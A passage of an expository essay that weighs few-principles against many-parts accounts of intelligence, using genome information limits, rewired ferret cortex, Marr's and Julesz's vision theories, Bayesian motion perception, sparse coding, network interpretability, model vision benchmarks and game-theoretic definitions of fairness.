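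Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one would take far more information. Nielsen allowed ten numbers for each connection and arrived at 70 quadrillion bits, about 560 million times the genetic figure. His total is about right if each number takes 64 bits, as is common in computing. Numbers half that length would halve the total without changing the conclusion.

The genetic figure needs more correction. Nielsen's 125 million matches the first full comparison of the two genomes, which according to *What makes us human* found 35 million single-letter substitutions and about 90 million inserted or deleted letters. But two bits identify a letter, not its position in the genome. Recording both takes about 330 million bits for the substitutions alone.

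*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly gapless genomes for six ape species and finds that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not align one-to-one with another. If those figures held for humans and chimpanzees, Nielsen's estimate would rise from 125 million bits to roughly 375 million to 820 million. That range is probably too high for the brain, because much of the mismatch is in repetitive DNA and some of it reflects the limits of alignment methods.

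The genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans only describes how to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, not how to build a brain from nothing. Nielsen acknowledges this, but guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in that difference. The safer figure is the whole genome, which holds at most about 6 billion bits, still less than a ten-millionth of 70 quadrillion.

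Nielsen's main conclusion, that the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, still holds after every correction. But this does not show that the brain's design is simple. A description of twenty-five million words is far longer than Newton's law of gravitation, and the genome is not written as an explanation. Nielsen hopes that a group of specialists could understand it collectively, but the genome may be more like a compressed file of Wikipedia than Wikipedia itself, containing the information in a form that people cannot readily read.

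The calculation also compares a compact description with an uncompressed list. If every neuron in a grid connects to its four nearest neighbours, that one rule describes all the connections, however large the grid. Much of the 70 quadrillion bits could be redundant in the same way. The rest has to come from chance events during growth and from experience.

### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, concludes instead from similar numbers that mammals have to grow their brains from general rules, because the genome is too small to list every connection. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) counts only the bits needed to specify which neurons connect to which. Naming one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion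 connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to list, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

Yet many animals are competent almost from birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. When deer mice of one species grow up with foster mothers of another, they still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is likewise a product of evolution, and that the genome encodes it as rules for wiring the brain, which are compact enough to fit within the genome's limited capacity.

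If Zador is right, the simple-learner view is a poor description of a young animal, which starts life with a great deal of particular knowledge. Someone who holds that view could still apply it to evolution. Zador himself describes evolution as a slow form of learning, which draws on the lives of countless individuals, and natural selection is a simple procedure. Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because rules short enough to pass through it are more likely to work in new situations. The human genome could have been much larger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times its size. (The lungfish is also a warning against treating the length of a genome as a measure of the brain it builds.)

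### A small "genome" for an artificial network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of wiring rules can encode a working skill. A large network performed a task, and a much smaller one, the "genome", generated the large network's weights. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help nerve fibres find their targets. Given the labels of two neurons, the genome network returned the strength of the connection between them.

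The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights. They rebuilt the large network from the genome network's output and repeated the cycle. For the task of reading handwritten digits, they ran 500 cycles. They then measured how well a newly built network performed before any training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks in the table.

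| Task | Compression of the weights | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

For the digits, 1,973 numbers in the genome network were enough to generate the large network's 636,010 weights. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the genome had captured their arrangement and not just their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Training a simulated cheetah to run was harder, and the main results for that task used only 4.9-fold compression.

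Lillicrap and Kording argued that nobody can explain what a trained network does except by pointing to its weights. At least for reading digits, there is a description hundreds of times shorter than the weights, but it consists of 1,973 numbers inside another network, which is hardly an explanation. The method also searched for large networks that were easy to compress, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces compressible ones.

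The bottleneck helped less with learning. Networks that came from a genome started ahead, but on the photographs they improved at the same rate as the others. Compression only sometimes kept what was useful for other tasks. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures, but one trained on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters.

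Even the best of these ratios is far below the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation. Shuvaev and colleagues also note that their genome improved by copying what each trained network had learned, which biological inheritance does not allow.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

A genome can save space by describing a single circuit and repeating it. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is built this way. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, though each has its peculiarities. Given this similarity, either area might be able to perform the other's function, and Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this possibility.

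One day after the ferrets were born, the researchers cut off the sound input to the relay station that feeds the auditory cortex. They also destroyed one of the usual destinations of nerve fibres from the eyes. Some of those fibres grew into the auditory relay instead, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as it developed.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested the animals as adults by showing them stripes tilted at different angles and measuring activity across the surface of the cortex. In normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells prefer the same angle, and patches with different preferences meet at points like the centre of a pinwheel. (These cells respond to the tilt of a line or edge, though Nielsen describes them as responding to the direction that light comes from.) The auditory cortex of four rewired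 ferrets had developed a similar map, and individual cells there were as selective as those in normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

The new map was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and a quarter as many pinwheel centres per square millimetre. The sideways connections within the cortex had also changed, forming a pattern between the normal auditory and visual ones. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization".

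It is less clear how well the ferrets could see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up experiment in which ferrets learned to respond one way to light and another way to sound. When a light reached only the rewired pathway, they gave the response they had learned for light, and they largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could also tell apart stripes of different widths, though less finely than with normal vision. But the tests did not require them to use the angle of the stripes, which the new map represented, and recognising an object would be much harder still.

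Makin and Krakauer deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They favour an explanation that Sur's group had also suggested, in which the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. This explanation counts against an endlessly flexible cortex, but it still supports much of the few-principles view, because one procedure would serve both sight and hearing. It is unclear whether the procedure extends further. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the experiment would have worked if the signals had gone to the front of the brain, where the circuits are different. The cortex is also only part of the brain, and Minsky's argument from anatomy drew on hundreds of regions with different structures.

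### The visual cortex of people born blind

Blindness from birth is a natural version of the ferret experiment. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to touch and sound, and it seems to help with at least some tasks. Makin and Krakauer cite a study in which magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors that blind people made in reading Braille. They caution that the effects of such pulses spread to other brain areas.

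*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that blind people's visual cortex also takes part in language, arithmetic and memory. It responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar, and people whose visual cortex responds more tend to do better on grammatical tasks. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025) compared 20 blind and 20 sighted people and found that the blind group's visual areas responded more strongly to spoken words. Part of the difference arose because activity in those areas fell below its resting level in sighted listeners.

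According to Makin and Krakauer, such results mostly reflect weak inputs that everyone has and that grow stronger without competition from the eyes. Xiao and colleagues doubt that this can explain responses that depend on grammar or on the difficulty of a sum. Other findings in the same review suggest limits on what the visual cortex can learn. In people born without eyes, activity in neighbouring visual areas is still linked in a pattern that follows the layout of the visual field. Makin and Krakauer add that children as old as 12, after surgery for cataracts they were born with, can see something immediately and are fooled by a common visual illusion, so their visual cortex could evidently still process visual input.

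A cortex with a widely shared circuit and an inherited plan of long-distance connections would fit most of this evidence. The circuit could process many kinds of information, and the connections would determine which kinds it receives.

### Areas for faces, places and words

The strongest evidence for specialised parts is that certain areas do the same job in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. One area on the underside of the brain responds mainly to faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble with faces. Others respond to places or written words. People often infer that genes build separate machinery for each of these jobs.

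Inheritance clearly plays some part. Zador points out that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces the first time they see them. In people born blind, the face area responds when they feel a face with their hands, and the place area responds to scenes they explore by touch. These areas can therefore develop in people who have never seen a face or a place.

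The word area is harder to explain this way. It is in a similar place in most readers, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area specifically for reading. The area also became active in sighted people who had learned to read Braille by touch. Reading probably takes over an area whose existing abilities and connections happen to suit it.

Artificial networks weaken the inference further. The neuroscientist Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed largely separate parts for the two, although nothing in their design required this. A likely reason is that the two tasks need different information. Faces share the same overall layout, so telling them apart depends on small differences, which telling a chair from a dog does not require. If the same units served both tasks,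 improving performance on one could worsen performance on the other, so training can reduce error by using separate units for each. One general learning procedure can thus produce specialised parts, so finding such parts in an adult brain does not show that the genes specified them.

These networks do not explain why the face area is in the same place in different people. But fixing a location may require much less genetic information than building a face recogniser. Xiao and colleagues describe evidence that brain areas differ in their long-distance connections from early in life, and that these differences are partly genetic. Face recognition would be likely to develop in an area that receives detailed signals from the centre of gaze and is well connected to regions involved in social life. The genome would then have to specify only the connections, and the brain could learn most of the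 rest. But newborns can already tell faces apart, which suggests that the genome specifies somewhat more than the connections.

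## Vision as a test case

Recognising faces is only one of the problems a visual system has to solve. Researchers have worked on many of the others for decades, in brains and in machines, so we can check how their theories turned out. In 1977, Marr sorted several of these problems into those he thought had clean theories and those he thought probably needed a set of processes.

Shape from shading was one of the clean cases, because the physics of light determines what there is to compute. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, and its brightness falls with the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces. An observer who knows where the light is can therefore work back from brightness to slope. A single brightness value fits several slopes, so the observer also has to assume something about the surface, such as that it curves smoothly.

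Stereo vision estimates depth by comparing two images of the same scene. If two parallel cameras of focal length f are a distance B apart, and a point appears shifted by a distance d between their images, the point is fB/d away. With cameras 6.5 cm apart and a focal length of 2 cm, a shift of 1 mm means the point is 1.3 metres away. The hard part is deciding which point in one image matches which point in the other. Marr and Poggio's theory relied on two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so it should have at most one match. Surfaces are mostly smooth, so depth should change gradually almost everywhere.

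Marr suspected that separating a figure from its background, by contrast, was several problems under one name, because it depends on many facts about how solid objects look in images. Researchers would have to find these facts one at a time, and each would let the system handle somewhat more complicated pictures. The one early AI program that Marr considered a real success as a set-of-processes theory was also a vision program. David Waltz wrote it to interpret line drawings of blocks, using a long catalogue of the ways edges and shadows can meet at a corner.

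A clean theory can also depend on a messy one. Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed that people represent a three-dimensional object roughly as a stick figure, with coordinates attached to the object. The theory is clean, but a system must find the object in the image before it can build the stick figure, and that again requires separating figure from ground. Most of Marr's clean examples came from the early stages of vision. He thought these stages were probably easier, and warned that a theory of an early stage may reveal nothing about the later ones.

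### Julesz's theory of texture

Marr's example of a clean but probably wrong theory came from Bela Julesz of Bell Laboratories. People can see at a glance where one texture ends and another begins, as at the edge of a lawn. Julesz proposed that they can do this only if the textures differ in first-order or second-order statistics.

The first-order statistics, as Victor (2005) defines them, are the fractions of the image at each grey level. The second-order statistics give, for every displacement d, the probability that a point has grey level a and the point d away from it has grey level b. Landy and Graham describe measuring these as placing a line segment of fixed length and direction at every position in the image and recording the grey levels at its two ends.

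A chessboard and a grid of squares coloured by coin tosses have the same first-order statistics, because both are half black. But neighbouring squares on the chessboard always differ, while in the random grid they differ only half the time. The theory correctly predicts that people can tell them apart. It also makes the bolder prediction that two textures with the same pair statistics will look alike at a glance, however much they differ in their patterns of three or more points.

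This fitted a lot of data, but it failed in both directions. Julesz found textures with different second-order statistics that people could not tell apart. *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics* (Julesz, Gilbert and Victor, 1978) then reported textures that people could distinguish effortlessly even though their three-point statistics matched.

An easy way to make a texture of this kind is to toss a coin for each row and each column of a grid, then colour each square black if its row's coin and its column's coin differ, and white if they match. Any three squares behave exactly like three independent coin tosses, but the four corners of any rectangle include an even number of black squares. Every row is therefore either a copy of the first row or its negative, and the grid looks coarse and blocky compared with a random one.

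In *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons* (1981), Julesz gave up the original theory. He argued that people distinguish such textures by conspicuous local features, which he called textons, and that the visual system does not compute second-order statistics across a whole texture. This was closer to Marr's account, in which people first group the marks in an image by several untidy processes, some with seemingly arbitrary biases toward vertical or horizontal arrangements.

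The old theory has since turned out to be a better approximation than this history suggests, possibly because people are most sensitive to the statistics that vary most from one natural scene to another. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* tested this idea by measuring 66 kinds of local correlation in photographs and using them to predict how easily people would see differences between artificial textures. As predicted, correlations among more than two points were hard to see. The paper also predicted people's thresholds for over 300 two-point correlations, with a typical error below 13 per cent.

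That supports a different general principle from Julesz's rule, which still fails because the blocky grid is easy to see. The principle is that the visual system devotes its limited capacity to whatever is most informative in the world. Looking only for a rule about the order of the statistics would have missed it. Marr was right to suspect that the true explanation was of another kind, though here it may be less messy than he expected.

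### A bag of tricks

The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran is known for doubting that perception follows general principles. People often summarise his position by calling perception a "bag of tricks", a collection of shortcuts that evolution kept because they worked. In their 1986 article *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, Ramachandran and Stuart Anstis attributed the way people see ambiguous motion to "some tricks that reflect a built-in knowledge of properties of the physical world".

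Some of the evidence comes from simple displays of dots. Suppose two dots at opposite corners of an invisible square disappear, and two dots appear at the other corners. The dots can seem to jump either sideways or up and down. Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski report in *A Critique of Pure Vision* that when a screen shows many such squares at once, viewers always see all the dots jump the same way. If the visual system interpreted each square separately, viewers would sometimes see a mixture of the two motions.

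In another display, a dot on the left blinks on and off beside a solid square on the right. Viewers see a blinking dot, but if they hear a tone in the left ear when the dot appears and in the right ear when it vanishes, they see it move right and hide behind the square. Churchland and colleagues use such results to argue against the idea that vision proceeds through a strict series of stages, each independent of the later ones and of the other senses. These results are also a problem for the separable-parts view, at least if the parts are meant to be stages that researchers can study in isolation.

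The case for tricks was especially strong for illusions of motion. A small part of the visual system responds to only a small part of a moving edge, and from there it can detect how fast the edge moves at right angles to itself but not how fast it slides along its own length. The system must therefore combine measurements from several edges, and it seemed to do this by different rules on different occasions. For example, a thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when it contrasts strongly with its background, but diagonally when the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts.

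One rule finds the only motion consistent with all the edges, which is the correct answer. Another averages the motions at right angles to each edge, which gives the diagonal. Researchers could fit the data by assuming that the brain switches between these rules, but with enough switching they could fit any data.

### One assumption about motion

In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) replaced the rules with a single calculation. They assumed that measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion, then calculated the velocity an ideal observer would consider most probable.

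The best estimate of speed is a weighted average of what an observer measures and what they expect. Suppose an observer measures a speed of 10 and expects speeds near 0. The best estimate is 5 if the measurement and the expectation are equally uncertain, and 9 if the measurement has only a ninth of the expectation's variance. Less reliable measurements therefore make things appear slower. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog, where low contrast makes their own motion seem slower than it is.

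For a moving image, the most probable velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) is the one that minimises

Σ (Iₓvₓ + Iᵧvᵧ + Iₜ)² + (σ²/σₚ²)(vₓ² + vᵧ²).

Iₓ, Iᵧ and Iₜ are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally, vertically and over time. The first term measures how badly a velocity fits these changes, added up over the image. The second term penalizes speed, where σ is the amount of noise and σₚ is the spread of speeds the observer expects. Only the ratio of σ to σₚ affects the answer, so the model has one adjustable number.

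Suppose the sides of a thin rhombus face 30° and 50° away from its true direction of travel, while those of a fat one face 5° and 75° away. Suppose also that each pair of sides has equal weight and that the penalty at high contrast is 0.0025 of that weight. Cutting the contrast to a tenth also cuts every change in brightness to a tenth. Since the formula squares these changes, the penalty becomes 100 times as important. The formula then gives these estimates.

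| Shape | Contrast | Error in direction | Apparent speed (true speed = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | High | 1° | 98 |
| Thin | Low | 30° | 69 |
| Fat | High | Less than 1° | 100 |
| Fat | Low | 4° | 80 |

The two pairs of sides on the thin rhombus face nearly the same way, so they give little information about motion in the other direction. A slower, diagonal motion fits the faint image almost as well as the true motion, and the preference for slow motion is enough to favor the diagonal one. On the fat rhombus, the two pairs face very different ways, and no slow diagonal motion fits both pairs. The same formula produces the pattern that had seemed to need two rules.

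Weiss and colleagues showed people faint moving rhombuses, from thin to fat, and the model closely matched the directions of motion that viewers reported. Changing the model's adjustable number a hundredfold did not alter the overall pattern, and no value could make it predict that people would judge the motion of thin shapes more accurately than that of fat ones. The model also reproduced several illusions that other laboratories had measured with moving stripes, including some that researchers had explained with two separate mechanisms.

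The model correctly predicts that low contrast makes stripes look slower, but it gets the exact relationship between contrast and perceived speed wrong unless one adds a step for how the eye and brain register contrast. It also can't represent rotation, expansion or several objects moving at once. *Slow and Smooth* (Weiss and Adelson, 1998) had dealt with some of these cases by adding a second assumption, that neighbouring points tend to move in similar ways. This helps to explain why a fat ellipse seems to change shape as it turns while a narrow one seems rigid. A preference for smooth motion might also explain why all the jumping dots seem to move the same way, but it can't explain the dot that moves when people hear a tone, because neither assumption involves sound.

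There was also no direct evidence in 2002 that slow motion is more common. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, called the exact distribution an educated guess and recommended measuring it in natural scenes. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, instead used people's own judgements to constrain a refined version of the model. That improves the description of human vision, but an assumption inferred from people's judgements can't also explain those judgements.

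A broader objection is that the visual system could behave like an ideal observer without calculating like one. A set of separate tricks, each tuned by evolution, could produce much the same results as a single unified strategy. *Bayesian Perception*, from Washington University in St. Louis, points out that nearly optimal performance nonetheless tempts researchers to conclude that the brain uses one such strategy everywhere. In Marr's terms, the ideal-observer model is a theory of what the visual system computes and why, and does not specify the algorithm.

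The two sides are closer than they sound, because Ramachandran's tricks reflect knowledge of the physical world, and so does the assumption that things usually move slowly. They disagree mainly about how many such pieces of knowledge there are. For motion, one or two assumptions have replaced a surprising number of special rules. Edge's *Selection and Perception* gives a candidate for another part of vision, the principle of generic views, which says that people reject interpretations that depend on a coincidence. A straight line in a picture could be a circle seen exactly edge-on, but nobody sees it that way, because almost any other viewpoint would have revealed the curve. A few dozen such principles would still be a long list, but much shorter than a list with a separate trick for every illusion.

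### Edge detectors from one objective

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its cells respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a single objective could produce detectors like these.

They took small patches of photographs of natural scenes and looked for a set of basic patterns, φᵢ, that could be added together in different amounts, aᵢ, to rebuild any patch. The objective was to minimise

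Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ),

where I is the original patch. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second is a penalty, S, that grows as more of the amounts differ from zero, and λ sets its importance. The system therefore has to describe each patch accurately while using only a few patterns at a time, which is why this method has the name sparse coding. Nobody told it to look for edges. But after training, most of its patterns were small striped patches, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the preferred stimuli of cells in V1.

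This is one of the best results for the few-principles view. It explains a fact about brain cells in terms of a goal and the statistics of the world, and it fits well with the finding on textures. But Olshausen was cautious about how far it went. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a 2004 chapter with Field, he argued that scientists understood only about 15 per cent of what V1 does.

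The figure is roughly the share of V1 cells that researchers had studied multiplied by the share of those cells' activity that models could explain. If each share were 40 per cent, for example, the product would be 16 per cent. The first share is low because electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells and researchers tend to keep the ones that respond to their stimuli. The second is low because models that worked on simple bars and stripes did much worse on natural scenes. A version of the slides, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, includes a cell whose response to a film had a correlation of 0.36 with the model's prediction, so the model explained about 13 per cent of the variance.

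Closing the gap may not require more principles. The 2019 study *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared networks that predicted the responses of V1 cells in macaques. Some started from standard edge filters, and others from a larger and more varied set of patterns produced by sparse coding. The second group's predictions were much better, especially for cells that earlier work had found to prefer complicated shapes. So part of what the edge-detector account left out may follow from the same objective, when the model can learn more than edges. But predicting responses to pictures better doesn't explain what the cells contribute to seeing, and Olshausen described the next areas of the visual cortex as work still to be done.

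### Vision that networks learned

Engineers spent decades designing the stages of object-recognition systems by hand. A typical system of the 2000s used a formula to summarise the directions of the edges in each small region of a photograph, then counted how often each kind of summary occurred. Only the last stage, which turned the counts into a label such as "cat", learned from examples.

In 2012 a trained network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each. It missed the right answer on about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with about 26 per cent for the best hand-built entry. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to networks.

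A basic weakness of the hand-built systems was that their designers had to decide what information to keep at the first stage before knowing what the last stage would need, and later stages could not recover what the first had discarded. Training adjusts every stage of a network together, so an error in the final label changes even the earliest detectors. The networks needed over a million labelled photographs and fast graphics processors, neither of which had been available in Marr's time. If separating figure from ground depends on a great many facts about images, as Marr thought, learning those facts from data has an advantage over adding them by hand one at a time.

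Sutton counts this among his bitter lessons. His list of discarded ideas includes edges and generalised cylinders, the shapes on which Marr and Nishihara based their stick figures. But the first layers of AlexNet and its successors learned edge detectors much like those found in V1 and produced by sparse coding. The engineers had been right about what the first stage should detect, but were much less successful with the later stages.

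Researchers partly understand InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to classify ImageNet photographs. From 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a series of articles, beginning with *Zoom In*, that traced how some of the network's units work. One family of units detects curves, and different units in the family respond most strongly to different orientations.

To test this interpretation, the team generated the image that excited each unit most, and it showed a curve. They also checked which photographs excited the unit, and drew artificial curves to measure how its response changed with angle and radius. When they rotated a curve, one unit's response faded as the next one's grew. They then examined the weights and found that earlier units excite a curve detector if they detect short lines and curves along its arc, and inhibit it if they detect them at conflicting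 angles. Finally, they set weights by hand to match this description, and the resulting artificial detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This last test is the most convincing because it would have failed if the description had left out anything essential.

A later unit detects cars. It combines three units from the layer before, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it near the top of its field of view and inhibit it near the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. This mechanism is easy to follow and fairly close to what an engineer might have tried.

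These circuits are good evidence for the separable-parts view, since people could study them one at a time. They also show that trained weights can contain something simple. Detecting curves involves tens of thousands of weights, but a few sentences are enough to explain what they do. But much of the network remains unexplained. The team catalogued the first five layers, about a thousand units, and could not interpret all of them. They published no comparable catalogue of the later layers, which contain most of the units, and the known circuits together do not explain how InceptionV1 classifies a photograph. The car detector becomes harder to follow in the next layer, where the network spreads the information over units that also respond to other things, such as dogs (researchers call this superposition). The parts that researchers chose to write about are also probably clearer than the average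 part.

### Where leading models still misread pictures

Today's leading models can discuss photographs, read charts and navigate a computer screen, but vision remains one of their weaker abilities. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the models had to look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that had no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

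The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and four closely related versions of each question, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols.

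The 73 per cent figure is a share of errors, so it depends on how many of the questions involved pictures and how hard those questions were. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in early trials, so the exam over-represents whatever those models found difficult in the spring of 2026. But a different test points to the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. It attributed 53 per cent to misreading what was visible, 41 per cent to wrong guesses about things that could not be seen, such as a person's intentions, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic applied to correct facts.

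One explanation is that reasoning can't recover information that an earlier stage failed to pick up. A model that has miscounted the mugs can reason about its count at length and still be wrong, whereas it can find a slip in algebra by rereading the symbols. Later stages of the hand-built vision systems likewise couldn't recover what the first stage had discarded. If so, perception is a separate kind of problem, as Marr thought. He argued that theories of early vision need have little to do with theories of more central processes.

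People can get around this by looking again, as when someone unsure about a mug looks back at it. Human eyes jump to a new point every 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Churchland and colleagues stress that people's goals help determine where they look. *Humanity's First Exam* used single questions without outside tools, so a model could not, for instance, enlarge part of the picture. Some of the gap between seeing and reasoning may therefore come from how the models take in images, and might shrink in systems that can inspect a picture repeatedly.

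Perception is also not one ability in these models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divided it into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but was behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in colour perception. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed every attempt at 62 per cent of the counting questions, compared with 25 per cent of those on recognising contours. If all 21 abilities depended on one general skill, a model that was better overall should have been better at nearly all of them.

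Models already outperform people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested both on distances and positions in scenes where something had moved. On questions such as whether an object was within a given distance, people were right 71 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 86 per cent, although the two groups answered different sets of questions. People often failed to account for the movement. When it had changed which object was nearer, they answered correctly only 54 per cent of the time, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement. The models had no built-in geometry, so a general learner can evidently acquire a sense of space that its designers never specified. Yet the same kind of training has left them unreliable at counting mugs, which suggests that a learner acquires visual abilities unevenly, one at a time.

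## Fairness as a test case

Abstract concepts such as fairness are a harder test than vision for anyone who expects short explanations. Theories of vision can draw on physics, because light falls on surfaces in the same way whoever is looking. Theories of abstract concepts have no similar external regularity to draw on. People apply the word "fair" to wages, queues, referees, taxes and slices of cake. These uses might share a short definition, or the word might cover a set of rules that people learned separately.

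### Three clean definitions

The simplest candidate is equal division, in which n people get 1/n each. This works for money, but people often want different parts of a thing. If one person loves icing and another hates it, giving each of them half the icing wastes half of it.

Envy-freeness uses each person's own valuation instead. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Two people can achieve this if one cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally and the other chooses. But the cutter gets exactly half the cake by her own valuation, while the chooser may get a piece he values at 75 per cent of the cake (Quanta Magazine, 2016). In a classroom example from the University of Kentucky (2012), three people each pay $12 for a cake in three pieces. Alex values the pieces at $12, $8 and $16, Bart at $12, $16 and $8, and Carl at $12 each. If Alex takes the third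 piece, Bart the second and Carl the first, nobody envies anybody and no trade would help. Yet Alex and Bart each get a piece they value at $4 more than they paid, while Carl gains nothing.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, applies when people produce something together. Imagine that the members of a group arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. A person's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

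φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is what a set of people S can earn without the others, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out person i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley derived the formula from four conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule meets them all. The shares must add up to everything the group earns (efficiency). Two people who would add the same amount to any set of the others must get the same share (symmetry). Someone who never adds anything must get nothing (the dummy player axiom). A person's share of two projects taken together must be the sum of their shares in each (additivity). Equal division violates only the dummy player axiom, so a large disagreement about fairness comes down to whether someone who contributes nothing should get anything.

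A small example shows how much the rules can differ. One person owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a pair sells for 1. The right-glove owner completes a pair unless he arrives first. He therefore completes one in four of the six possible orders of arrival, so his Shapley value is 2/3. Each left-glove owner completes a pair only when the right-glove owner arrives first and he arrives second. This happens in one of the six orders, so his Shapley value is 1/6.

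Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, analyses the same game using the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by breaking away. Here the core contains only one division, which gives everything to the right-glove owner. If a left-glove owner were getting anything, the other two could drop him and split his share.

| Rule | Right-glove owner | Each left-glove owner |
|---|---|---|
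| Equal division | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Core | 1 | 0 |

It is hard to say which row is fair without knowing more about the gloves. If three sisters found them in their grandmother's drawer, thirds seem right. If three strangers each knitted a glove to sell, and two of them made left gloves despite knowing that right ones were scarce, the Shapley value looks better. If one of the left-glove owners needs the money for medicine, neither seems right. The function v is the same in all three cases, so our judgements must depend on information that v leaves out.

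### How impartial people divide money

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, tested how people with nothing to gain would divide the earnings of a group. They give the example of three musicians who can earn $900 as a trio. As duos, the first and second could earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None of them can perform alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200.

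In the main experiment, three participants earned baskets of imaginary goods by taking a quiz, and other participants saw what each combination of baskets was worth and divided the total. On average, their divisions lay about 37 per cent of the way from equal shares to the Shapley value. For the musicians, that would mean about $337, $300 and $263. A formula with this one adjustable number explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the average divisions. The participants dividing the money clearly violated the dummy player axiom by giving some to people who added nothing.

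The weight on the Shapley value hardly changed when the researchers assigned the baskets at random, but it rose by about half when they described the same problem as a story about musicians. With that weight, the first musician would get about $355. de Clippel and Rozen cite the economist James Konow's view that justice is "context dependent, but not context specific", meaning that the same principles apply widely but how much each one counts depends on the situation.

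This is good evidence for a short theory, at least of a narrow kind of problem. But the experiment removed most of what made the glove stories differ. Nobody was poor, related to the others or to blame for anything, and the participants saw a list of numbers, which made arithmetic an obvious approach. Individuals also varied in how far they moved towards the Shapley value. And if researchers have to measure the weight again in each new situation, the theory doesn't explain how people arrive at it.

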